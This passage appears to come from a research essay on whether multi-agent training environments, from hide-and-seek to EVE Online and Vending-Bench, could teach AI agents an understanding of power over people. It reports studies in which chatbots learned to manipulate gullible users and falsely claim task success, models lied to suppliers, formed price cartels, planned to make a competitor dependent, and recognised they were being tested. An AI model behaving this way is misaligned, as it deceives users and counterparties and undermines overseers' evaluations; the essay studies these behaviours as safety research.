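Now suppose the port has a harbour master, but everyone in it carries on with their own plans whatever the agent does, so its social influence, in the sense of the previous section, is zero. It can still lock the clerk in his office or move crates while he sleeps, so force and information still work, but money and permissions don't. In a milder version, people respond by fixed rules, and the clerk always accepts any form with a stamp on it. The agent could then predict and control him completely, as one can a vending machine, but it couldn't learn about suspicion, resentment or people banding together, which are among the main reasons that power is hard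 to keep.

Finally, suppose money, permits and closures all work normally, but the agent earns reward only for solving a sliding puzzle in a back office, where nobody can help or hinder it. Translating languages and classifying proteins are a bit like this, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives them as examples of tasks that don't seem to require strategic awareness. An agent with only a policy would learn nothing about the port. But an agent that learns to predict everything it observes, as DreamerV3 does, might learn a fair amount by watching the harbour master through the window. If it used the same model to plan its moves in the puzzle, it could be strategically aware to some degree even though power had never helped it earn reward.

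So premise 2 is stronger than necessary for agents of this kind. In practice, such an agent would have rather poor evidence, because it would have no reason to try the levers itself. A designer who trained the agent on many different goals would also struggle to keep power irrelevant to all of them.

An agent that learns from scratch therefore needs people whose decisions depend on its actions, at least one lever that works through those decisions, somebody whom others can stop, and lasting effects that it can see. Rewards for power, an off-switch of its own and a full set of levers help but aren't strictly necessary. Variation is harder to classify, because an agent with a built-in world model might learn an accurate one in a monotonous port, while an agent without one would probably learn only habits.

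### Five worlds compared

The table compares worlds from the earlier sections with EVE Online, a space game that human players have shaped since 2003. Google DeepMind chose it for a research programme in 2026. The last column describes the live game, but the research starts on a copy without players.

| | Hide-and-seek | XLand | Minecraft | Generated worlds | EVE Online (live) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
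| People who respond | Other learning agents | Trained agents and scripted players | Mostly animals and monsters; teammates in the Gemini run | Generated characters of unknown accuracy | Human players |
| Levers | Force, through walls and locks | Force, for a few seconds | Force and tools; shared information in the Gemini run | Whatever the prompt describes; speech in Genie 4 | Money, permissions, information and force |
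| Power to stop the agent | Opponents can trap it | Opponents can remove it for three seconds | Monsters can kill it, but in the Gemini run it came back | Only if the prompt includes it | Rivals can ruin it and allies can expel it |
| Lasting consequences | 240 steps | Two minutes | 27 hours in the Gemini run | A few minutes | Years |
| Revealing observations | Objects and agents in view | Objects and players in view, but not others' goals | Images, or text with exact positions | Images, plus sound in Genie 4; details drift | Markets, maps and messages, but not private plans |
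| Variation | Random arenas, one game | Vast, but from few parts | Random maps, fixed rules | Wide scenery, weak on complex interactions | Players keep changing their strategies |

None of these worlds lets an agent gain computing power. The Gemini players would have benefited from more, since each had a program running only about 40% of the time and spent the rest reading results, thinking and writing the next program. But nothing in Minecraft would have made them think faster. An agent that had learned from scratch in any of the five worlds could answer Carlsmith's first question, about access to more computing power, only by analogy with something else.

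The Gemini run also had an off-switch outside the game. Researchers watched on a live dashboard and could pause or stop the run at any time, but never needed to. A fifth agent, the Observer, checked the players' claims and reported on them without playing. So although people had complete power over the agents, the agents had no chance to learn from experience how people used it.

### EVE Online

EVE Online's players share a universe of more than 7,000 star systems, where they mine, manufacture, trade and fight. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes a player-driven economy with real supply and demand, and a landscape shaped by alliances, conflicts and diplomacy. Tom's Hardware reports that the game has between 200,000 and 300,000 active users a month, and that some of them succeed through politics, deceit or scams (*Google's DeepMind to train AI on player actions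 in quarter-million-player MMORPG*).

The rules give players many reasons to engage in politics. In the safest systems, computer-controlled police destroy anyone who attacks another player without provocation. The most dangerous systems have no police, and player alliances hold territory there and decide who may use their gates. The largest ships can jump between systems only if another ship lights a beacon at the destination, so a pilot needs a trusted ally or a second account. Losses are also expensive. In January 2014, a missed payment left a system called B-R5RB open to capture, and the 21-hour battle that followed destroyed 75 Titans, the largest class of ship.

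The studio behind the game, formerly CCP Games and now Fenris Creations, became independent of its owner, Pearl Abyss, in May 2026. At the same time, it announced a research partnership with Google DeepMind, and Google took a minority stake in the studio (Fenris Creations, 2026).

Moufarek and Bolton chose EVE because it demands four abilities that they consider essential for frontier AI:

- learning new skills in a changing world without forgetting old ones;
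- remembering things for far longer than today's models can keep them in context;
- planning over weeks, months or even years;
- dealing with many other agents through cooperation, competition, negotiation and trade.

In *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of “Living Games” to the Test*, Scarr (2026) contrasts these timescales with SIMA 2's short memory of its interactions, which results from a limited context window that helps it respond quickly. Google DeepMind doesn't list an understanding of power among its aims, but such an understanding would be very useful to an agent that could plan for months and negotiate with alliances.

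The first of the programme's three stages uses an offline copy of EVE Online on a local server. The second moves to EVE Frontier, a separate game in which players can program some of the structures, to study how humans and agents can coexist in a lasting world. Garratt (2026) adds in *For all humanity* that outside developers can extend EVE Frontier without the studio's permission, so an agent there may have to cope with new rules as well as new people. In the third stage, Google DeepMind would consider bringing agents to the live EVE Online or to EVE Vanguard, a shooter set in the same universe, but only once their capabilities are mature. Gemini already gives new EVE players advice drawn from other players' answers, but it does so as a help system and has no interests of its own in the game.

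No research results seem to have been published as of early December 2026. Moufarek and Bolton's August article describes plans, and the studio's chief executive told Garratt in May that he expected papers to follow. He also said that the AI first needs time to learn the basics of EVE, as humans do.

### What is left without the players

The chief executive, Hilmar Pétursson, wrote in *A New Era* (2026) that the first research copies of EVE have no connection to the live server. This protects the players from half-trained agents, but it also removes most of what would make EVE useful for learning about power, because the agents have no human players to deal with. In the same letter, Pétursson credited the players with EVE's wars, friendships, betrayals and markets.

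An empty copy of the environment keeps the map, the costs and the police. But the police follow fixed rules, like the clerk. They always bring enough force to win, and an agent can't bribe or persuade them, so it only needs a habit of not attacking anyone in the systems they police. Without rivals, holding territory mainly requires paying the bills.

The researchers could fill the copy with other learning agents. Self-play might then produce alliances and betrayals, because the agents would compete for territory and trade. But these agents wouldn't need to sleep, go to work or keep their friends interested in the game, all of which affect who turns up for a 21-hour battle. Copies of one policy might also coordinate in ways that people can't. An agent could therefore learn to predict this society very well and still be wrong about humans in important ways.

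Agents built on language models would probably produce more familiar politics. In *Emergence World* (2026), each agent has a role, such as conflict mediator or resource strategist, and keeps a diary. It also stores its history with every other agent, including alliances, conflicts and a level of trust, so an old quarrel can affect a much later meeting. A new agent trained from scratch among such agents could learn a lot about reputation. But as with Genie 4's characters, some of that knowledge would come from human data, and the designers chose in advance to record trust and alliances.

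Recordings of real players are another possibility. They could help an agent predict people, because real people made the decisions, but they can't show it how people would react to its own attempts at influence. For example, a recorded commander attacks the same system at the same hour even if the agent has just bribed half her fleet.

It isn't clear whether Google DeepMind plans to use recordings. The Tom's Hardware headline refers to training AI on player actions, and the article describes initial research into player behaviour on isolated servers. Fenris Creations' announcement mentions only testing and evaluating models on the offline version.

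The reward also matters, and Moufarek and Bolton don't specify one. They observe that the real world has no scores or rule books, and EVE's players largely choose their own aims too. An agent that had to keep an alliance together for a year couldn't ignore politics, but one rewarded only for mining ore in a safe system might ignore it almost completely.

### Could non-human opponents be enough?

A defender of the four-premise argument might reply that a training world doesn't need people. Control follows a general pattern, in which anyone who holds what others need can affect how those others act. An agent that met this pattern in hundreds of games against very different opponents might learn the general form and then recognise it in an engineer beside a power switch. Carlsmith's definition of power gives this reply some support because it isn't specific to humans.

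The reply is more convincing for some levers than for others. Blocking a doorway works on almost anything that moves, so an agent can learn it from non-human opponents. But permissions depend on what a particular group of people accept. An agent might correctly see that the engineer controls something it needs, and still not know that she has a manager, that there is a second switch, or that an odd request will make her phone a colleague. These facts determine what would happen if the agent tried to stop her.

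The results so far are not encouraging either. Building shelters didn't help the hide-and-seek agents enclose a cylinder, and XLand's general training didn't teach its agents to lead a follower to the right floor. Neither world offered many different ways to control others, so training against more varied opponents might work better, but nobody has yet shown this. An abstract concept of control would probably be most useful as a head start, which could reduce how much experience with real people an agent needs. Premise 4 concerns whether the concept would carry over at all.

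If "people" means humans, premise 2 is false of hide-and-seek, XLand and the Minecraft worlds in which DreamerV3 trained. If learning agents can stand in for people, hide-and-seek barely satisfies it, since agents have only one means of influence and episodes last 240 steps. The live EVE Online could probably satisfy it for an agent with a suitable reward, but the offline copy can't until somebody populates it. Everything on the list looks technically feasible, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives a reason to expect developers to try to build such an environment. People want to use AI systems to pursue business, military and political objectives, and the obvious way to train a system for such work is in a world where influence over people is rewarded.

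## Learning to model and learn from other agents

Premise 3 holds only if an agent learns a model of the people it influences. Most experiments on this use simple artificial partners, so it is fairly easy to check what the agent has learned about them.

### When prediction pays

In an autocurriculum, each agent's learning changes the world the others face, so what an agent has learned about the value of an action can become wrong when another agent changes its behaviour. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) notes that standard methods ignore this and treat the other agent as a static part of the environment.

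An agent can keep relearning as its partners change, or it can learn to predict them. Prediction helps when partners differ. Suppose an agent earns a point in each of ten rounds for choosing the same door as its partner. If every partner always goes left, an agent that always goes left earns 10 points, and prediction adds nothing. If half of the partners always go left and half always go right, that agent earns 5 points on average, while one that guesses in the first round and then copies its partner's first choice averages 9.5.

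### Four ways of taking others into account

The customs clerk in the simulated port can illustrate four things an agent might learn about someone else:

- **A fixed reaction.** The agent brings its forms at half past eleven because that has worked before.
- **A prediction of behaviour.** It expects this clerk to leave for lunch at noon because he has done so all week.
- **A representation of goals and beliefs.** It expects him to look for his stamp where he thinks it is, because he wants to use it.
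- **A way to shape his learning.** It hands in perfect forms for a month so that he learns to stop checking them.

| Distinction | Test | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reaction or prediction | The agent watches a new clerk, who leaves at eleven every day | With a fixed reaction, it still comes at half past eleven. If it predicts, it comes before eleven |
| Prediction or beliefs | Someone moves the stamp from the desk to a cupboard, once while the clerk watches and once while he is away | If it has learned only that he goes to wherever the stamp is, it expects him at the cupboard both times. If it represents his beliefs, it expects him at the desk when he missed the move |
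| Beliefs or shaping | The agent can give up profit now to make a clerk less suspicious later. One clerk learns from experience and another never changes | If it shapes others, it gives up profit only for the clerk who learns |

The stamp test also distinguishes beliefs from fixed reactions, and the test with two clerks distinguishes shaping from the other three abilities, so together the three tests distinguish every pair of abilities. Each situation has to be new to the agent, because enough practice could turn any of the right answers into a habit. The four abilities don't form a sequence in which each requires the one before, since an agent can shape another learner quite effectively without representing its beliefs.

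### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

An agent may appear to understand its partners when it has only got used to them. This is a particular problem in sequential social dilemmas, games in which cooperating or defecting takes many steps instead of a single move. Cleanup and Harvest, the apple-gathering games from the social-influence experiments, are examples.

Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, measures how well trained agents deal with unfamiliar players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced 21 game worlds for two to sixteen players and about 85 test scenarios. Agents can train in a world without limit, but never with the players they will meet in the test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that because the agents already know the physical world, the test isolates how well they handle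 new players. In some scenarios the unfamiliar players are a minority, and in others they are the majority and the agent has to fit in with their conventions. In other scenarios, every player is a copy of the same agent.

Leibo and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps in each world. Some agents received their own reward, while others received the group's average. In a stag hunt, where the best result requires several players to take a risk together, two kinds of group-reward agent did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts but scored close to random in the tests. They had only played with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. In Cleanup, however, only the group-reward agents learned to do significantly better than random.

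In a game about keeping two chemical cycles running, some agents did well with familiar and unfamiliar partners but badly with copies of themselves. Each had specialised in one part of the work and relied on others to do the rest.

A good training score is weak evidence that an agent has a general model of others. A good test score would be better evidence, though an agent could also get one by acting cautiously, if that works against most unfamiliar agents.

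### A network that predicts false beliefs

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, ran a test close to the stamp test on a neural network called ToMnet. ToMnet observes other agents moving around an 11-by-11 grid and predicts what they will do, but doesn't act itself. One part of the network summarises how an agent behaved in earlier episodes, another summarises what it has done so far in the current one, and a third uses both summaries to make the predictions.

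The observed agents could see only the 5-by-5 area around them. Each had to step on a marker and then collect whichever of four objects it preferred. One time in ten, stepping on the marker made the objects swap places. An agent too far away to see the swap would head to where its preferred object had been.

ToMnet observed the whole grid, including every swap. The team trained it on 40 agents and tested it on 40 others. It correctly predicted that agents would change course after a swap they could see and carry on as before after one they couldn't. Versions trained without any swaps made the same predictions.

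A simpler rule, that distant changes generally matter less to an agent than nearby ones, could explain part of this result. ToMnet's predictions did change gradually with distance, without a sharp boundary at the edge of the agent's view. Better evidence comes from a mixed population in which some agents could see further than others. ToMnet had to infer from an agent's past behaviour how far it could see, and its predictions varied accordingly.

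Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet to report what an agent believed about the location of each object. This required the agents' own reports of their beliefs as training data, and the researchers doubt the method would scale to the real world, where such reports are much scarcer. They say an important next step is to put ToMnet inside an agent that has to act among others.

### Shaping a learner in the prisoner's dilemma

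Shaping is where knowledge of another agent comes closest to power over it. The standard test is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Foerster and colleagues use these payoffs for each round:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | −1 | −3 |
| Player defects | 0 | −2 |

Whatever the partner does, defecting gains the player 1 point and costs the partner 2.

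Suppose a learner cooperates with probability q in every round. A second agent, the shaper, copies the learner's previous move with probability x and otherwise defects, so in the long run it cooperates with probability xq. Their average payoffs per round are

Shaper: −2 + 2q − xq

Learner: −2 + 2xq − q

Let x and q both start at ½. If the shaper treats the learner as static, it considers only how its own payoff changes with x. That slope is −q, or −½, so the shaper copies less. The slope of the learner's payoff with respect to q is 2x − 1, which becomes negative once x falls below ½, so the learner cooperates less. Both end up always defecting and get −2 each.

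Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, instead evaluates a policy against the opponent as it will be after its next learning step. Here that step changes q by η(2x − 1), where η is the learner's step size. The shaper's slope gains an extra term, which multiplies the effect of q on its own payoff (2 − x) by the effect of x on the learner's step (2η):

Slope = −q + 2η(2 − x)

With η at 0.6, the starting slope is −0.5 + 1.8 = 1.3, so the shaper copies more. Once x rises above ½, the learner does better by cooperating, so q rises too. The slope is still positive when x and q reach 1, so the two agents settle on full cooperation and each receives −1.

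In the experiments, each agent had five adjustable probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. When a LOLA agent met an ordinary learner, it got −1.28 and its partner got −1.54, so the ability to shape its partner's learning was an advantage.

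LOLA also worked in the Coin Game, where a player earns a point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time, while ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. But these LOLA agents had direct access to their opponent's network parameters. When they had to estimate the parameters from the opponent's behaviour, the figure dropped to about 60%.

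### From built-in shaping to learned shaping

LOLA's designers built a model of how the opponent learns into the method. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, note that LOLA considers only the effect on the opponent's next update. A later method, M-FOS, treats many of the opponent's updates as one long game, so the agent can learn by trial and error how its behaviour affects what the opponent learns. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) gives agents long records of play in which they can detect a partner's learning.

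Garcia Segura and colleagues tested shaping with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. Each trial consisted of five games of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updated its network after every game, while the shaper updated only after all five and kept a running count of past outcomes in its prompt. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other. A shaper could steer its opponent into behaviour that the shaper then exploited. In games where the players' interests overlapped more, it could improve the result for both.

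The worked example can easily produce this kind of exploitation, which game theorists call extortion. If the shaper copies only 60% of the learner's moves and defects otherwise, 2x − 1 is still positive, so the learner still gains by cooperating. The learner ends up cooperating every time and gets −1.8 per round, slightly better than the −2 from mutual defection, while the shaper gets −0.6.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that agents can learn extortion without a built-in model of how others learn. Their agents played 100-round games, half against another learning agent and half against a simple player defined by five random probabilities. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

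An agent trained only with the simple players learned to work out each one's strategy and adapt to it within a game. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of this adaptive agent, learned to extort it. When two extorting agents then trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents trained on the full mixture of partners also ended up cooperating, but only when they had to infer what sort of partner they faced. They ended up defecting if the team told them who their partner was or trained them only against another learner.

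One of the two learning methods in this study is unusually good evidence for premise 3, because its agent plans with a learned model of how another agent will respond. It learns to predict the whole course of a game, including its partner's moves, and chooses its actions by simulating continuations. The other method has no such model, but it also led to cooperation.

### Learning from experts

Other agents can also teach an agent about the world. An agent might learn how a lock works by watching someone open it. However, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) found in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary reinforcement learners usually ignore experts. In the simplest methods, each update is proportional to the reward that follows the agent's own actions. If the agent watches an expert open the lock but receives no reward in that episode, the update is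 zero.

One way to help an agent learn from experts is to make it predict what it will see next. When an expert does something unexpected, the prediction is wrong, and the network can learn from that error even without a reward. Researchers tested this in a game with three identical-looking goals, which players had to visit repeatedly in a hidden order. Each correct visit earned 1 point and each mistake lost 1.5. Agents that trained alone, or among experts but without the prediction task, stopped after the first goal. With the prediction task, some runs still failed completely, but most agents ended up better than the experts. The successful agents waited while an expert found the order and took the penalties for mistakes, then followed it.

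These agents also did well in new mazes with new experts, but they could become dependent on help. One agent gradually lost its ability to play alone. When Ndousse and colleagues changed its training so that 75% of the episodes had no expert, it could still use an expert's help, and it did better alone than agents that had always trained alone.

DeepMind extended this work to a 3D world with hills and obstacles. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the aim was an agent that could watch a demonstration of the right order and continue after the demonstrator had left. The measure of success compares the agent's score when the expert stays throughout, when it leaves halfway and when it never appears:

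CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert's score. If the expert scores 20, an agent that only follows might score 20, 10 and 0 in the three conditions, which gives 0.75. An agent that also remembers could score 20, 20 and 0, which gives 1. An agent that doesn't need the expert gets about 0.

Bhoopchand and colleagues removed the training ingredients one at a time:

| Ingredient removed | Result |
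|---|---|
| Expert | The agent avoids the goals and scores nothing |
| Memory | The agent scores nothing |
| Extra task of predicting the expert's position | The agent treats the expert as background noise and scores nothing |
| Expert's absences during training | The agent follows but doesn't remember |
| Gradual increase in difficulty | Much weaker results in complex worlds |

With all five, the agent kept the skill for some time after the expert left. It saw a demonstration for 900 steps and then continued alone for several more 900-step periods, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. Its network didn't change during the test, so it held the knowledge only in its working memory. Visiting the goals in either direction earned the same reward, but every circuit the agent completed in 1,000 trials followed the expert's direction. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning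 Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), reports a score of 0.85 on new four-goal tasks with recordings of a human demonstrator. All the recordings came from one member of the team, so the result is weak evidence of how the agent would cope with people in general.

The agent also copied incorrect demonstrations and kept repeating the wrong route after the expert had left, despite losing points. It had trained only with near-perfect experts, so it had no incentive to check whether an expert had the right information or the same goal. Bhoopchand and colleagues expect that training with more varied experts would teach it to copy selectively. They consider it an open question whether this kind of training can produce theory of mind.

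### Language-model agents among strangers

The gap between knowing and acting also appears when language models interact with other agents. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them sensibly. They found that many open-source models predicted their partners well but struggled to adapt to them, even when the partners were extremely simple.

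Most theory-of-mind benchmarks measure only literal theory of mind. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that reasoning makes models more robust on such tasks. But a model that answers consistently when the question is reworded could still fail to act on its answer.

The Concordia Contest tested language-model agents in conversation with unfamiliar partners. Concordia is a simulator in which players describe their actions in words and a game master decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five kinds of situation. In one, workers decide whether to strike against a boss who can cut their wages. In another, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and must keep their own villagers satisfied. These situations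 capture far more of how power works among people than a prisoner's dilemma does.

Twenty-five teams wrote agents without knowing which scenarios or partners would appear in the final test. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline intended to act rationally. The expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of these skills that a scenario required: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion.

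These scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Every team had to use Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024 that sometimes produced irrelevant text. Several participants also reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, so their agents may have overspecialised, much as the Melting Pot agents did. But the contest does show that broad knowledge of human affairs alone doesn't make an agent good at dealing with strangers.

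### From simple partners to people and institutions

Premise 3 holds fairly well for simple partners. Agents can learn to predict others when those others vary, their behaviour is visible, and training rewards prediction directly or indirectly. At least one kind of agent then uses what it has learned to plan.

The models are tiny, though. Weis and colleagues' simple players consist of five probabilities. ToMnet had to learn which of four objects an agent preferred, how far it could see and what it had seen so far. The cultural transmission agent had to remember either a route or an order of goals, and the researchers don't know which it remembered. These abilities also belong to different systems. The network that predicts false beliefs doesn't act, and the agents that practise extortion don't need to represent their partners' beliefs.

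An engineer deciding whether to switch off an agent has beliefs about it, which may include what it is trying to do and whether its recent helpfulness is sincere. To predict what she will do, the agent would have to represent those beliefs. ToMnet didn't have to do this, because the agents it observed had no information about it. An extorting agent does affect what its partner expects of it, but only in the sense that the partner adjusts its chance of cooperating.

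Institutions add another difficulty because their power doesn't depend on any one person. If the harbour master in the simulated port retires, her successor can still close a warehouse. An agent that had modelled only her habits would have to learn his from scratch, while one that understood the office would expect him to have the same authority before seeing him use it, and would probably take its forms to him on his first day. None of these experiments with agents trained from scratch included an office that one player could inherit from another.

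## Training with people who can be influenced

The most direct way to satisfy premise 2 is to make a model's reward depend on how a person responds to it. Several groups have trained language models this way, mostly with simulated people, and the models soon learned to mislead or manipulate some of those people. But the models had already learned a lot about people from text, so it is hard to tell what this training added.

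### Chatbots that learn from ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to please simulated users. The model had already had safety training and behaved well in almost every test conversation. Each round of the new training had three steps:

1. The chatbot talks to a batch of users, played by another language model.
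2. The user model rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations become good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth become bad ones. Training makes the chatbot more likely to reply as in the good examples and less likely to reply as in the bad ones.

The users came to the chatbot for four kinds of help:

| Conversation | What earns a high rating | What the chatbot learned |
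|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Approving of a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket, with a tool that always fails | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user takes the risk and enjoys it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

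These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, even though the chatbot could discover them only through random variation in its replies. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

In the first version, every user rewarded bad conduct, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of those users independent-minded and the rest easy to influence. The chatbot could read notes on each user's history and character. Even when only 2% of users were easy to influence, it learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible.

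A small minority can have this effect because of how the training selects its examples. Suppose two users in 100 rate approval at 9 and honest advice at 3, while the other 98 rate approval at 2 and honest advice at 8. Honest advice for everyone gets an average rating of 7.90, and approval for everyone gets 2.14. Approval for the two and honest advice for the rest gets 8.02, barely better than honesty with everyone. But the chatbot trains on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations, which will include those rated 9.

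Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could mislead a developer. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but the chatbot could still learn bad conduct from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking conversations, it stopped falsely claiming success and instead discouraged people from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the original training, and none at all when only 2% of users were easy to influence.

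Williams and colleagues also let a trained chatbot reason privately before replying. Its reasoning nearly always presented encouraging a harmful habit as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its decisions, so it is weak evidence of a plan to manipulate.

The study's users were simulated, but the problem also occurs with real people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions. The stakes in that experiment were lower.

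This training rewards influence over people more directly than hide-and-seek or XLand does, but it leaves out most of what makes power hard to keep. The chatbot replies only once or twice in each conversation, and users can't share their experiences with each other or switch the chatbot off. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse.

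### Customers, voters and travellers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages or social media posts in pairs, and an audience of 20 people with different personalities chose between the messages in each pair. In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to imitate the winning messages and the reasoning behind them. In the other, it also learned to predict what each audience member had thought.

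The models usually became more persuasive, and their conduct usually got worse. With the second method, Qwen's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Llama's decrease was the exception, as misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure.

El and Zou also asked real people to choose between product descriptions. These people preferred the trained Llama's description to the original model's in 520 of 925 cases (56%), almost exactly the share among simulated customers.

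Predicting the audience's thoughts is a simple way of learning to model people, so comparing the two methods is relevant to premise 3. In direct contests, models that had learned to predict thoughts narrowly beat those that hadn't, with average win rates of 50.2% in sales, 51.2% in elections and 51.6% in social media. Most of the gain in persuasiveness didn't require this extra training, although a model could learn something about its audience just by imitating messages that worked.

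*CONSCIENTIA* (2026) trained two groups of language-model agents with opposing goals in a simplified New York. One group tried to cross the city efficiently, while the other, whose identities were hidden, tried to persuade them to take routes with more advertising. Repeated training produced some selective trust and deception, but the agents remained very easy to persuade. The setup resembles an autocurriculum, though its strategic results so far are modest.

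### MACHIAVELLI

Earlier work used fictional people. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, introduced by Pan and others in 2023, consists of 134 human-written text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player reads a scene and chooses an action from a list. Labels mark actions that involve deception, theft or other misconduct, or that reduce other characters' well-being. The benchmark also measures power as the sum of an agent's effects on physical energy, money, well-being and social standing.

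Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained a separate reinforcement learner on each of ten games. They compared these learners with a language model, LLaMA 2 7B, that they only tested. Points are a percentage of the maximum, and the other figures are relative to random play, which counts as 100:

| Agent | Points | Power | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|
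| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learner | 29.7 | 164 | 162 |
| Reinforcement learner with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Reinforcement learner with a filter on its choices | 15.6 | 96 | 100 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 101 | 104 |

The ordinary learner scored well but gained more power and behaved worse. The harm penalty came from the original benchmark and applied during training. The filter is Mujtaba and colleagues' own method, which needs no retraining. It combines the learner's probability of choosing each action with a probability based on that action's predicted harm:

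π(a) = (1 − α)P_learner(a) + αP_filter(a)

Suppose the learner would lie with probability 0.8 and the filter gives lying a probability of 0.1. With α at 0.5, as in the table, the agent lies with probability 0.45.

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that there is a necessary trade-off between reward and ethical behaviour. The trade-off seems fairly mild in these games, since the harm penalty removed about nine tenths of the increase in power and violations but lowered the score by only 7%. The language model's conduct is little evidence for or against a trade-off, because it scored barely better than random play. *TextQuests* (2025), a later benchmark, tests language models on text games and also scores the harm they do.

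Results on MACHIAVELLI are weak evidence that an agent understands power. The labels describe what an action does in the story, and an agent can choose the action without representing that effect. None of the ten games had more than 2,000 scenes, and each learner trained for 50,000 steps, so it could have memorised many of the choices that earned reward. The characters also follow a script, so they can't grow suspicious in ways the writer didn't plan. The learners also used a pretrained text encoder, so they had some help from human writing.

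### Simulated businesses

Most business simulations test models but don't train them. The original *Vending-Bench* (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine, and early models often lost track of what was happening. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated orders as delivered when they hadn't arrived, failed to stock the machine and tried to close the business.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as possible. Suppliers may overcharge, cheat or go bankrupt, and customers may demand refunds, so dealing with people is a large part of the task. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. According to *AutoVend* (2026), later benchmarks include online stores and a supermarket, which are also evaluations.

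In September 2026, Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 and found that all three lied to suppliers (*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). The company counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one run, after its supplier refused it a discount, Opus told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, and the competitor matched them.

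But lying wasn't necessary for success. GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned $15,515 on average, compared with $9,235 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it each time, whereas the earlier Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games.

The closest case to strategic awareness comes from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Claude Fable 5 planned to supply a competitor with goods, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", so that it could dictate his prices. The model represented how controlling supplies would give it power over someone else and used this in a plan, which fits much of Carlsmith's definition, within a simulated market. It was not trained on this benchmark, so it must have already had the idea or worked it out during the run.

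But it may have learned the idea from other business training. Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.7 on business skills and on dealing with adversarial agents, but left this training out of Opus 4.8 after finding that it had contributed to misbehaviour. Anthropic reports substantially lower rates of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found fewer price cartels and better conduct overall, but lower profits. This suggests that practice in business settings can affect how a model treats people, but the two versions also differ in other ways.

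A model may also know about the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details from the benchmark's paper, including how it calculates sales. The model suspected that the people it was trading with were fake and that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, so it was partly responding to the test's designers.

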